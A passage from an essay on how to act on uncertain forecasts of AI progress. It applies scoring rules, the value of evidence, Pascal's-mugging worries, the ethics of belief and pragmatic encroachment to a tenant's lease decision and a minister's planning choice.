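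∫ (q − c) dc, taken from c = p to c = q, which equals (p − q)²/2.

If p is too high, she takes precautions she should have declined, and the calculation gives the same result, which is half the amount by which the error worsens the expected Brier score. Acting on 0.15 when the evidence supports 0.30 costs about 1.1% of the loss on average, or £56 a decision if the loss is £5,000. Acting on 0.90 costs 18%, or £900, because an error four times as large costs sixteen times as much.

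This is a special case of a theorem that the statistician M. J. Schervish published in 1989. Levinstein uses it to explain why accuracy is useful to someone who doesn't yet know what she will have to decide. The loss she can expect from acting on a credence is a proper score, like Brier's. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) states the general result that a scoring rule is proper if and only if it measures the losses in some decision problem. Nadia therefore can't expect to gain by acting on a credence other than her own, however bad an error would be.

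The figure of (p − q)²/2 depends on thresholds being spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Richardson thinks low ones are more common in practice. Suppose a person's thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.20, with none above. If her evidence supports a probability of 0.50 but she acts on 0.90, she loses nothing, because she takes every precaution either way. But if her evidence supports 0.05 and she acts on 0.15, she loses 2.5% of L on average, five times what the formula gives. Someone considering only cheap precautions against early AI should therefore take most care over the difference between 5% and 15%. Someone considering giving up a pension has a much higher threshold and should worry more about the difference between 50% and 90%.

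Levinstein handles such cases by weighting each threshold by how likely a person is to face it and how much would be at stake. He doubts that any standard score fits real life exactly. Insurance is worth much more if the chance of a house fire is 1% than if it is 0.01%, but a chance of one in a million is, for practical purposes, the same as one in ten million.

To simplify, he also assumes that a person's actions don't affect whether the event happens, that her beliefs don't affect it either, and that holding the belief is neither pleasant nor painful in itself. The first two assumptions hold for Nadia's lease. The first fails for a government whose rules could delay AI. The second may fail for a company that speeds up its research because it expects AI soon, since that could make its forecast come true. The third fails for anyone who loses sleep over a short timeline.

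### What a better forecast is worth

Before she signs, Nadia could look for better evidence. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Torsell finds the same idea earlier in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and a book by Savage.

Without the evidence, a person must choose one act to cover everything the evidence might have shown. With it, she can choose a different act for each result. She can always do what she would have done anyway, so having the choice can't make her worse off in expectation. If P(e) is the probability of result e, and V(a, e) is the expected value of act a once she has seen e, then

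Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ V(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × V(a, e).

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. If each American state adopts the tax regime that gives its residents the highest total income, the country's total income will be at least as high as under any single national regime. The two sides of the formula are equal only if one act is best whatever the evidence shows.

A perfect forecast would let Nadia buy the clause only if AI was going to take over her work. With F at zero, she would expect to pay 0.3 × £1,000 = £300, instead of the £1,000 she pays now. The forecast is therefore worth £700 to her, and no forecast could be worth more.

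A realistic report will be worth less. Suppose it has a 40% chance of raising her credence to 0.60 and a 60% chance of lowering it to 0.10. In the first case she buys the clause for £1,000, and in the second she goes without it, at an expected cost of £500. Her average cost is 0.4 × £1,000 + 0.6 × £500 = £700, so the report is worth £300. Another report might move her credence to either 0.36 or 0.24. Both are above the 0.20 threshold, so she would buy the clause either way, and the report is worth nothing for this decision. Many revisions of published timelines must likewise leave many of their readers' decisions unchanged.

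A perfect forecast is worth more when false alarms are expensive. It would save Nadia £1,050 if F were £500, and £1,200 if F were £1,000. Someone who dreads acting on a false alarm therefore has good reason to pay for evidence.

Good's theorem applies only if the evidence is free, and waiting for evidence often has a cost. Suppose the realistic report will appear in six months, when the landlord will charge £2,000 for the clause. If the report raises her credence to 0.60, she will still buy the clause, because going without it would cost an expected £3,000. But the average cost of waiting is now 0.4 × £2,000 + 0.6 × £500 = £1,100, which is £100 more than buying the clause today. A safety measure that takes years to build has the same problem on a larger scale, because it may be too late to start by the time the evidence convinces everyone.

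The proof also assumes that looking doesn't change the event and that people revise their credences by Bayes' rule. Ahmed and Salow think its conclusion can fail even when these assumptions hold. They imagine an unmarked clock face with one hand that can point in any of sixty directions. A person who glances at it can narrow the direction only to the true position and its two neighbours. For 60 cents she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53, her glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so she bets on even and loses. If the hand is at 52, she bets on odd and loses. Because she loses in this way at every position, she would do better not to look.

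The trick works only because she can't tell exactly which three positions her glance has left open. If she could, she would know that the hand was at the middle one. Someone who reads a published forecast can see what was predicted, so this exception seems minor for timelines. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people whose beliefs are too imprecise for a single probability. This difficulty is more relevant, because many people's beliefs about AI timelines are that imprecise.

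### Tiny chances of vast losses

As L grows, C/L shrinks towards zero. If the loss is human extinction and includes every life that might have followed, L could be so large that a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would justify almost any sacrifice. Critics compare this to a "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money.

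*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard the problem is to avoid. In its example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

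Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has one of three unwelcome implications. On a reckless theory, it is worth trading any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast enough. On a timid theory, it is sometimes not worth accepting a slightly lower probability of a reward, however much larger the reward becomes. The third implication is that A may not be better than C even if A is better than B and B is better than C. Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, and timid if there is. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

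The threshold rule also has this problem, and no known solution is free of drawbacks. But a decision based on a credence of several percent doesn't require one. Even someone who rounds one-in-a-trillion chances down to zero would count a 5% chance in full. At a credence of 5%, a precaution with no extra false-alarm cost is worth taking if it prevents a loss more than twenty times its price. Nadia could apply that test to a £200 clause without putting a value on the human future.

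Larger probabilities are also easier to estimate accurately enough for a decision. If Nadia uses 0.05 when her evidence supports 0.02, she overstates the expected loss by a factor of 2.5. But a guess of one in a trillion could easily be wrong by a factor of a million. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds that anyone who takes such remote chances seriously must also consider countless others, including the chance that the precaution itself will do enormous harm.

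*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that ordinary reasoning about costs and benefits applies well below several percent, down to at least one in a million. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, for example, yet airlines train pilots for it and nobody thinks the training foolish. Credences about AI are usually far above one in a million. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that the people in AI safety its writer asked put the chance of human extinction within ten years at figures like 10%, 20% or 50%. The writer, who is much more sceptical, said perhaps 1%. Extinction requires more than early AI, so a credence in a short timeline can reasonably be higher still.

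A high credence in the danger isn't enough to justify a precaution, however. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* argues that the decision should depend on the chance that one's own act will make a difference. Suppose God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the stranger almost certainly can't change it. In the threshold rule, L must therefore include only the loss that the precaution would prevent. Nadia's clause is certain to work if she needs it. If it had only an even chance of holding up in court, it would prevent an expected £2,500 of the loss, and her threshold would double to 0.40.

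One person thinking of working on AI safety may have a very small chance of making the difference, though the same post argues that this chance is well above the level of a Pascal's mugging. A reply points out that small contributions add up. If 10,000 people together lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, each would account for an average reduction of one in a million. If they all stayed away because their own share was so small, the whole percentage point would be lost. A government choosing a policy for all of them can weigh the full percentage point against the full cost.

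Even when a risk is large enough for ordinary reasoning to apply, a precaution has to be worth its price. If Nadia's credence were 0.05, her expected loss without the clause would be £250, so she should refuse to pay £1,000 for the clause.

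## Whether bad consequences can be a reason not to believe a forecast

Nadia's table left something out. It listed what she would pay for buying the break clause or going without it, but it had no entry for what a belief might do to her. Suppose she becomes convinced that AI will take over her work by the end of 2028. She sleeps badly, turns away new clients because she sees no point in keeping them, and quarrels with her daughter. If AI then leaves her work alone, she will have gone through all this for nothing. A friend tells her she would do better not to believe the forecast, and his argument runs like this:

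1. If AI does not take over Nadia's work by the end of 2028, believing that it will would do her harm.
2. It may well not take over her work by then.
3. People should avoid states of mind whose expected effects are bad.
4. So Nadia should avoid believing the forecast.

None of these costs was in the table, so the friend isn't counting any of them twice. But Nadia could avoid some of them without giving up the belief, for example by no longer turning away clients. Losing sleep is harder to avoid while she's still convinced, and that kind of distress is a real cost.

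The second premise is true of nearly every forecast. Even together with the first, it doesn't show that the expected effects of believing are bad, because it leaves out what happens if the forecast is true. Suppose believing would cost Nadia £3,000 in lost work and lost sleep if AI stays away, but would gain her £9,000 if AI arrives, because she would have retrained in time. At her credence of 0.30, believing has an expected gain of 0.3 × £9,000 − 0.7 × £3,000 = £600. At a credence of 0.20, it would have an expected loss of £600. The friend may object that she could retrain without being convinced, but she could also keep her clients while convinced. If he counts the harm from actions that a belief prompts, he has to count the benefits from them too.

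The same argument can be made in reverse. If AI does take over Nadia's work, believing that it won't would harm her. It may well take over her work, so she should avoid believing that it won't. Anyone who accepts the friend's version has to accept this one, and the harm in it is no more far-fetched, since most of the forecasts Todd reviewed had been too slow. Together the two versions imply that Nadia should suspend judgement, but a third version could be made against that, since suspending judgement might also do harm.

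That leaves the third premise, which philosophers were disputing long before anyone forecast AI.

### Clifford, Pascal and James

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that had often needed repairs. The owner suspected that she was unsafe, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he put his suspicions out of his mind until he had what Clifford called a "sincere and comfortable conviction" that she was seaworthy. She sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths despite his sincerity, because his evidence gave him no right to the belief. Clifford thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

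The shipowner reasoned much as Nadia's friend does. If he wrongly believed that the ship was unsafe, he would waste the price of an overhaul. But his passengers bore the risk of his comforting belief, whereas Nadia would mostly be risking her own money. Clifford also objected to beliefs like hers. The Spectator quoted him that January as granting that a single unsupported belief might do no great harm, but warning that people who allow themselves such beliefs become credulous and "lose the habit of testing things". That warning is a claim about consequences, so someone who accepts the third premise could also follow Clifford's rule, provided that the damage to the habit outweighs the comfort. Clifford offers no evidence about how much damage one comforting belief does.

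Two centuries earlier, Blaise Pascal had argued that people should believe in God because of the consequences of believing. If God exists, believers gain an infinite reward, and even a small chance of that reward outweighs any finite sacrifice a religious life requires. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, notes that the philosopher Ian Hacking described Pascal's passage as the first contribution to decision theory. The same reasoning can also support doubt, since there might be a god who rewards honest doubters.

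In Pascal's wager, the reward goes only to believers, so nobody can get it by acting prudently without believing. But Nadia can use her break clause to get out of the lease whatever she believes about AI.

The American philosopher William James replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He argued that hopes and wishes may influence belief only in "genuine" options, those that are live, forced and momentous. An option is live if the person is to some degree willing to act on either hypothesis, and forced if there is no third possibility. James's example of a momentous option is an invitation to join the explorer Fridtjof Nansen's expedition to the North Pole. According to Princeton University's course notes on *The Will to Believe*, James's central thesis is that people may let their non-rational nature decide a genuine option when it "cannot be settled by intellectual means".

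Nadia's decision about the clause is forced. As the Princeton notes explain, any choice between doing something now and not doing it is forced, because declining to choose amounts to choosing not to do it. Whether she also has to choose a belief is less clear. James counts "Either accept this truth or go without it" as forced, and by that standard Nadia, with her credence of 0.30, has gone without the belief. But he thought this mattered in religion because people who go without the belief lose whatever good it would have brought them, just as disbelievers do. Nadia loses no such good, because at 0.30 she can still buy the clause, and it will protect her as well as it would protect someone who was certain.

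Credences cause another difficulty for James, who says that a willingness to act irrevocably is practically the same as belief. Nadia doesn't believe she will need the clause, since she thinks it more than twice as likely that she won't, yet she is willing to pay a non-refundable £1,000 for it.

Nadia can decide to be cautious without persuading herself of any particular probability, even if the evidence is imprecise. The evidence can't settle whether AI will take over her work, but it can show roughly how likely that is. If it supports only a range, say from 0.1 to 0.5, James's argument might still allow her to choose the hopeful end, but she doesn't need to. Her threshold of 0.20 lies inside the range, so she must decide whether to buy the clause, and she can do that while leaving the probability as a range.

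### Whether usefulness can be a reason

Evidentialists hold that only evidence can be a reason for a belief, while pragmatists hold that the belief's usefulness can be one too. Kelly, an evidentialist, discusses an athlete who has overwhelming evidence that she will do badly but would do better if she were confident. Believing that she will do badly harms her, but it still seems rational. An action that predictably defeated her goals would seem irrational, so Kelly has to explain why beliefs differ from actions.

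Kelly's explanation relies on the difference between having a reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. Suppose a man has strong evidence that he will have a bad day. He reads his horoscope in the hope of better news, forgets the evidence, and believes he will have a bad day because the horoscope predicts one. The evidence helped cause his belief, but the belief isn't based on it, so the evidence can't make the belief rational. Kelly thinks the benefits of a belief can likewise lead someone to form it, but the belief can never be based on them.

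Kelly tests what a belief rests on by asking what would make the person give it up. In his example, an agnostic decides that religious people are better off, lives among them and eventually comes to believe in God. When a despot who persecutes believers seizes power, she knows that her faith has become dangerous, but she doesn't stop believing. If he had seized power while she was still trying to believe, she would have stopped trying. So the benefits of faith were the basis for her efforts to believe, but not for the belief itself. Nadia could run the same test. Suppose she has talked herself out of the forecast in order to sleep, and her doctor then gives her a pill that lets her sleep whatever she believes. If her disbelief rested on its benefits, she should lose it once she has the pill.

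Kelly doesn't fully explain what it is for a belief to be based on a reason, and he claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to the pragmatists.

The philosopher Nishi Shah argued for evidentialism from the way people deliberate. His argument needs two principles, which Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* lists as Guidance and Transparency. Guidance says that a reason must be able to guide someone who is making up her mind. Transparency says that someone deciding whether to believe a claim can consider only what she takes to be evidence for it. When Nadia asks herself whether to believe that AI will take over her work, she ends up asking whether AI *will* take over her work, and how well she sleeps has no bearing on that. Pamela Hieronymi makes a related point by separating the question of whether a claim is true from the question of whether believing it would be good. Evidence bears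 on the first, and the benefits of believing the claim bear on the second. Philosophers call such benefits the wrong kind of reason for belief.

Pragmatists can resist either principle. The philosopher Patrick Bondy accepts Guidance but rejects Transparency, according to Syndicate. Guidance is also open to doubt. If Nadia's friends are planning a surprise party, she has a reason to come home early, but that reason can't guide her unless she knows about the party, which would spoil the surprise.

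Rinard (2017) makes the boldest pragmatist case in *No Exception for Belief*. In her example, someone receives a book about happiness and a machine with three buttons. One button takes her to a rainforest in Costa Rica, another plays a favourite CD, and the third makes her believe in an afterlife, although her evidence is strongly against it. According to the book, all three are linked to happiness. Most people would call it rational to visit Costa Rica or listen to the CD, but not to believe in the afterlife, and Rinard thinks this makes an unjustified exception for belief. Under her principle of Equal Treatment, whatever decides whether an action is rational also decides whether a belief is rational. If that is expected value, then a belief with the highest expected value is rational even against the evidence.

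Rinard can explain why evidence usually seems to matter so much. People who want to catch a talk, feed their children well or plan for retirement do better with true beliefs. She compares someone who always believes exactly what the evidence supports to a singer who always sings in tune. Singing in tune is nearly always the right policy, but not if a tyrant threatens to torture anyone who does it. In *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015), she goes further and argues that evidence for a claim is never a reason to believe it merely because it is evidence.

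Some of Rinard's examples are persuasive, such as the patient whose chances improve if she believes she will recover, and the couple who sincerely promise to stay together although about half of such couples divorce. But in these cases the belief helps to make itself true, whereas Nadia's opinion won't hasten or delay AI. Her case is closer to the afterlife button, where the evidentialists' view is more intuitive. They can say that pressing the button may be rational even though the resulting belief is irrational, much as it can be rational to cause oneself to act irrationally. Rinard would ask why nobody similarly separates the rationality of pressing the first button from the rationality of being in Costa Rica. An evidentialist can answer that being in Costa Rica, unlike a belief, doesn't represent the world, so it can't get the world wrong.

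Some positions fall in between. Reisner (2008) argues against the claim that only evidence gives genuine reasons for belief, in order to leave room for practical ones. Leary, in *Epistemic Reasons for Action*, raises a puzzle for people who accept both kinds. If practical reasons can bear on belief, it's odd that evidence and truth, which count for a great deal in what a person should believe, count for so little in what she should do. For example, Nadia would gain true beliefs by counting the tiles on her office ceiling, but that is hardly a reason to count them. *The Game of Belief* proposes a two-level view, in which only practical reasons have final authority over what to believe, but true beliefs matter so much in practice that the usual standards of evidence tend to settle the question.

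Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, argues from differences between the norms for action and those for belief. One difference appears when reasons are evenly balanced. Nadia may go to either of two equally good restaurants, but if the evidence for and against a claim is equally strong, she should suspend judgement rather than pick a side. Pragmatists therefore need to explain what she should do when both the evidence and the benefits are balanced.

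The dispute matters in practice, though less than it might seem. Suppose Nadia could lower her credence from 0.30 to 0.15 and gain better sleep worth £2,000 to her. By the formula for the average cost of a wrong credence, the error would cost about £56 for each decision with £5,000 at stake. Over twenty such decisions she would lose about £1,100 and come out almost £900 ahead. Rinard's principle would then favour the lower credence if nothing else mattered, while Kelly would call it irrational however well she slept. If Nadia's decisions were larger or more numerous, both views would support staying at 0.30.

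### Believing on purpose

Nadia has no machine with buttons, and Rinard admits that people who shut their eyes and try hard to believe that pigs fly will probably fail. But nobody can join a professional association that way either. They have to fill in forms, and this indirect control is still control. Rinard thinks it is just an accident that people have less of this control over their beliefs.

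Kelly describes methods that people already use to acquire useful beliefs. Someone offered a prize for believing that her office lights are on can turn them on. This is the most respectable method, because the resulting belief is true, but it isn't available to Nadia, who can't slow AI down. A parent who can't sleep until she knows her child has arrived safely can telephone, and Nadia could likewise look for evidence that the forecast is wrong. Kelly also describes a perfectly rational person who investigates further only where her present evidence is unwelcome. She always believes exactly what her evidence supports, yet Kelly expects her beliefs to drift towards the ones she would like to have.

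Probability theory limits how much comfort Nadia can get this way. If she revises her credence by Bayes' rule, the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the one she has now. Suppose she starts at 0.30 and keeps reading until she has either fallen to exactly 0.10 or become certain that AI will take over her work. If s is the chance that she stops at 0.10, then

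0.10 × s + 1 × (1 − s) = 0.30,

so s is about 0.78. More than three times in four, she gets the reassurance she wanted. The rest of the time she ends up certain of the thing she dreaded.

Pascal advised his unbeliever to take part in religious rituals and imitate the faithful. Kelly quotes others who mention keeping company with believers, looking only at favourable evidence, and hypnotism. To lower her credence, Nadia might have lunch only with people who laugh at AI forecasts. If she remembers why she chose them, their laughter should barely change her mind, because she would have heard it whatever the evidence was. It will substantially lower her credence only if she forgets why she chose them, and then she is deceiving herself much as the shipowner did.

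Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argues in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* that nobody can sensibly choose self-deception. To know whether a false belief will help, a person needs an accurate picture of what will happen with and without it. She would then have to forget that picture, and forget that she had forgotten it. If she never forms the picture, she is choosing blindly. His example is a driver who enjoys being overconfident and doesn't wear a seat belt. Whether the enjoyment is worth the risk depends on how likely the driver is to crash, which the driver can't estimate without knowing how well they really drive.

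The argument fits Nadia well. On the earlier figures, believing the forecast did her good on balance at a credence of 0.30 but harm at 0.20. She therefore has to work out how likely the forecast is to come true before she can tell whether she would be better off without the belief, and doing that gives her a credence based on evidence.

The argument works less well when a belief helps whether or not it is true. Rinard's patient can learn from medical studies that optimism improves survival without working out her own odds. Someone else can also do the calculation, as when a doctor decides not to volunteer a prognosis. And a machine like Rinard's could erase the calculation as soon as Nadia finished it. Yudkowsky is right that people can't do this by willpower, but that is a fact about human psychology, not rationality.

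In *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), Nate Soares defends methods that seem to avoid the choice between knowledge and bliss. One is to believe a useful falsehood in one mental compartment, for motivation, while still knowing elsewhere that it is false. If people can do this, they don't have to forget the truth to benefit from an error, and a step in Yudkowsky's argument fails. The method is most plausible for short efforts such as a hard week's work, where a mistaken belief in one's own stamina does limited damage and is soon corrected by experience. A false timeline is much harder to keep in a compartment, because Nadia uses her timeline for many decisions and would have to remember each time to consult the accurate one. If she always did, she would be using the false one as encouragement more than believing it.

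Self-deception does further harm when the evidence is changing, as it was between August and November 2026, when Lifland moved his forecast dates earlier by years. Someone who had taught herself in August to ignore such forecasts might have made a reasonable choice on that month's evidence, but she would also have lost her best chance of noticing when it stopped being reasonable. Someone who had taught herself to be sure that AI was coming would have the same problem if progress stalled.

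### Trading one truth for many

The benefits of a false belief discussed so far have been things like sleep and money. But someone who cares only about accuracy might also have a reason to believe something false, if that one false belief would lead to many true ones.

The best-known example comes from Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), and Konek and Levinstein retell it in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017). Emily is walking in a garden where a child is playing in plain view. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. Each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of 1 − x/2, where x is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her. If she believes her eyes and sets x at 1, each has a 50% chance of coming out, but if she sets x at 0, all ten are certain to come out.

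The Brier score makes it possible to work out what would serve her accuracy best. Her penalty for the child in front of her is (1 − x)². For each of the other ten, her best credence is the actual chance, 1 − x/2, and that leaves an expected penalty of (1 − x/2)(x/2). The total is

(1 − x)² + 10(1 − x/2)(x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

This penalty keeps rising from 1 at x = 0 to 2.5 at x = 1. By denying that there is a child in front of her, Emily takes the largest possible penalty on one claim and none on the other ten. If there were three children in the summerhouse instead of ten, believing the truth would give her the lower penalty, 0.75 rather than 1. Konek and Levinstein point out that the result depends on how one measures accuracy, but that a similar case exists for every measure.

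The earlier proof that honest credences get the best expected Brier score assumed that a person's credence doesn't affect the event, and here it does. Greaves concluded that under theories that make accuracy the goal of belief, a person should take the bribe, although it is plainly irrational to deny that the child is there.

Konek and Levinstein reply that such theories need to judge actions and beliefs differently. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter was on his list, he made his mistake in the shop, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the notes. An action is good if it makes the world match what a person wants, while a belief is good if it matches the world. If Emily wanted only accuracy, getting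 herself to believe that the child in front of her isn't there would therefore be a successful action, but it would leave her with an irrational belief. She would know that a different set of credences, with 1 for that child, fitted the world better than her own, but that adopting it would send some of the other children back indoors.

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, uses cases like this to draw the more sweeping conclusion that theories go wrong when they start from the value of true beliefs and work out from it what people should believe. His main example is an atheist scientist who can win a research grant only by sincerely believing in God. The grant would let her replace many false beliefs about her subject with true ones, but Berker thinks it obvious that this wouldn't justify her belief in God. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it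 ignores the separateness of persons when it sacrifices one person to benefit others. Berker argues that propositions are separate too, and that a gain in accuracy about one never justifies a belief about another.

One could avoid this problem by counting only how accurate a person's beliefs are now, which would rule out the grant. Berker replies with the case of someone facing a paradox, who knows that exactly one of three plausible claims is false but not which. He gives up and goes back to believing all three. He immediately gains two true beliefs and one false one, yet he isn't justified. If beliefs come in degrees, the grant case still holds, but this example seems weaker. Certainty in all three claims gives a total Brier penalty of 1, whereas a credence of two-thirds in each gives only 0.67, so someone pursuing accuracy has no reason to be sure of all three.

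A real version of it could arise in forecasting. Suppose a company hires only people who sincerely expect a rapid takeoff by 2028, and Ruth would learn more about AI there in a year than in ten years elsewhere. She might have good reason to want a credence higher than 0.2. But she would learn nothing about takeoff from the job until she started it, so on Berker's view, and on Konek and Levinstein's, her credence should still be 0.2 when she applies.

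### What Nadia can still change

Her friend's argument fails whichever side is right about belief. If the evidentialists are right, the third premise doesn't hold for beliefs. If Rinard is right, the premise holds, but Nadia then has to weigh all the belief's effects, including the good it would do if AI arrives, which her friend's first two premises leave out. High stakes might still affect how much evidence she needs before treating the forecast as settled, but that is a separate question from what her credence should be.

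Nadia can still do something about the harm he noticed. Much of it comes from fear, which she can reduce without changing her credence. Kelly describes a wild beast that is more likely to attack people who are afraid of it. Their fear is justified, but they still have good reason to calm themselves if they can. Nadia can take her doctor's pill or stop discussing AI after dinner, whether her credence is 0.30 or something else.

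Nadia can also choose what to suppose. Kelly thinks that supposing, unlike believing, properly depends on its consequences. In his example, a group that could survive an unlikely disaster only by taking extensive measures beforehand might decide to plan on the supposition that it will happen. This kind of supposing is called acceptance, and people can accept either that a bad outcome will happen or that it won't. Nadia could buy the clause and then run her office on the supposition that she will still be in business in 2029, which would stop her turning away clients. Bondy thinks belief involves something like a feeling that a claim is true, but also holds that people can choose what to accept.

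Finally, she can choose how much to read. If she stops following AI news, she has no grounds for lowering her credence, which should stay near 0.30 until she looks again. Before she signs the lease, the news could still change her decision. After she signs, she can reasonably leave it unread for the sake of her sleep until another decision comes up. The shipowner, by contrast, stopped thinking about his ship's condition before it sailed, when he could still have had it repaired. Someone who is more afraid of being caught unprepared can read more than usual for her own peace of mind, without raising her credence before she sees what she finds.

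## How sure one must be before treating a forecast as settled

Nadia gives a probability to AI taking over her work, but not to most of the other things her decision about the lease relies on. She assumes that the landlord owns the building, that a court would enforce the break clause and that the fee is £1,000. She could be wrong about any of these. But if she allowed for ten such doubts, her table would grow from two columns to 2,048, one for each combination of outcomes.

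Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, use this problem to explain why people have outright beliefs as well as credences. In their example, Renzo has twenty minutes to return a DVD or pay a $5 fine. An express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. Another train costs $2 but is as likely as not to miss his stop, so its expected cost is $4.50, and he takes the express. He could also allow for a one-in-10,000 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. That would double the number of cases he has to consider, but change the expected costs only to $3.0003 and $4.5002. If he allowed for a few more doubts of this kind, he would not finish calculating in time to return the DVD.

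Renzo can't consider which doubts are worth ignoring each time, because he would have to ignore some doubts to do so. People therefore need to automatically treat some uncertain claims as true. Ross and Schroeder think an outright belief is, at least in part, a disposition to do this. This disposition is only a default that gives way when being wrong would obviously have bad consequences.

On this account, a high credence isn't enough for belief. Someone who is 99% sure there will be no rapid takeoff before 2030 might still allow for that possibility in every plan she makes.

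### Higher stakes

Many philosophers think that how sure a person must be before relying on a claim depends on what is at stake. Much of their argument concerns a pair of cases that Keith DeRose formulated in 1992, as Barz notes in *A Remark on the Bank Cases* (2021). On a Friday afternoon, a man drives to his bank to pay in a cheque, sees a long queue and thinks of coming back on Saturday, remembering that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the first case, it hardly matters when he pays in the cheque. In the second, a large payment will bounce unless the money is in his account by Monday, and his wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours. Most people will say he knows the bank will be open on Saturday in the first case but hesitate to say so in the second, although his evidence is the same.

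One explanation is pragmatic encroachment, which Fantl and McGrath, in *Pragmatic encroachment*, define as the view that a claim's standing for a person, such as whether she knows it, depends on her practical circumstances as well as her evidence. In an earlier paper, which Weatherson (2005) quotes in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, they proposed that a person is justified in believing a claim only if it is rational for her to "prefer as if" the claim were true. If the bank will be open on Saturday, the man does best to go home now. In the second case it would be irrational for him to prefer going home now, so by this principle he isn't justified in believing that the bank will be open. DeRose himself thinks the cases differ because the standard for "knowing" something varies with the conversation in which people use the word.

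Weatherson argues that stakes affect whether a person's confidence in a claim amounts to belief, but not how confident she should be. In his example, Harry and Louise are running for a train when another passenger calls out that it's a local, the kind that stops at their station. Both should now be about 90% confident that it is. If they are wrong, Louise will get home a few minutes late, but Harry will miss the start of his daughter's soccer game, so Louise should board and Harry should wait. On Weatherson's account, a person believes a claim if supposing it true would change none of her preferences among the options she is seriously considering. Louise wants to board anyway, so she believes the train is a local. Harry wants to wait but would want to board if he supposed the train was a local, so he doesn't believe it is.

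Ross and Schroeder object that this makes beliefs too unstable. In their example, Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but she wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny. On Weatherson's account, she would stop believing it as soon as someone offered her the bet. It seems more natural to say that she still believes it but won't rely on it for that bet. Weatherson has since changed his account, and in *Knowledge* (2024) he calls it a mistake to identify beliefs by what comes out of a person's deliberation instead of what goes into it.

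Other replies depart less from the ordinary view. McGrath's *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* examines the idea that the man at the bank knows just as much in both cases, but that high stakes can stop what he knows from being a good enough reason to act. Leary's *Banks, Bosses, and Bears* argues that the stakes give him only a practical reason not to believe, a kind of reason evidentialists don't accept.

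These views have much the same consequences for someone using a forecast. Under nearly all of them, credence depends only on the evidence, and under all of them, a person can be confident enough to rely on a claim for one purpose but not for another.

### A minister and two forecasts

Marta, a government minister, is preparing a long-term plan for her country's colleges and public services. Her officials ask her to rely on the forecast that there will be no rapid takeoff before 2030. Suppose her evidence supports a credence of 0.90 in that forecast. If she relies on it and takeoff comes, the mistake will cost £40 billion. If she plans on takeoff and it doesn't come, she will have closed courses and dismissed staff for nothing, also at a cost of £40 billion. For £3 billion, she can keep the main parts of the plan reversible and review them each year.

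| Cost in £ billion | Rapid takeoff before 2030 | No rapid takeoff before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan on no takeoff | 40 | 0 |
| Plan on takeoff | 0 | 40 |
| Keep the question open | 3 | 3 |

The expected cost is 0.1 × £40 billion = £4 billion if Marta plans on no takeoff, and 0.9 × £40 billion = £36 billion if she plans on takeoff. Keeping the question open costs £3 billion, so she should do that, even though she is 90% sure there will be no takeoff. By Fantl and McGrath's principle, she isn't justified in believing outright that there will be none.

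Let M be the cost of either mistake, K the cost of keeping the question open, and p her credence in takeoff. As long as K is less than half of M, keeping the question open is best when

K/M < p < 1 − K/M.

Higher stakes make it harder to settle on either forecast, because they widen the range of credences at which Marta should keep the question open. With the figures above, that range runs from 0.075 to 0.925. If each mistake cost only £10 billion, it would run from 0.30 to 0.70, and she could plan on no takeoff. If the evidence changed and supported a credence of 0.85 in takeoff, she should plan on takeoff with £10 billion at stake but still keep the question open with £40 billion at stake.

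People often apply this reasoning to only one of the two forecasts, and treat a lack of proof for that one as permission to rely on the other. A sceptic may say that preparing for takeoff would be so disruptive that the government needs very strong evidence first, and should carry on as usual until it has that evidence. But a plan to carry on as usual past 2030 relies on there being no takeoff, and a mistake about that would also do serious harm. Someone who fears being unprepared may argue that the government should plan as if takeoff will come, because nobody has shown that it won't.

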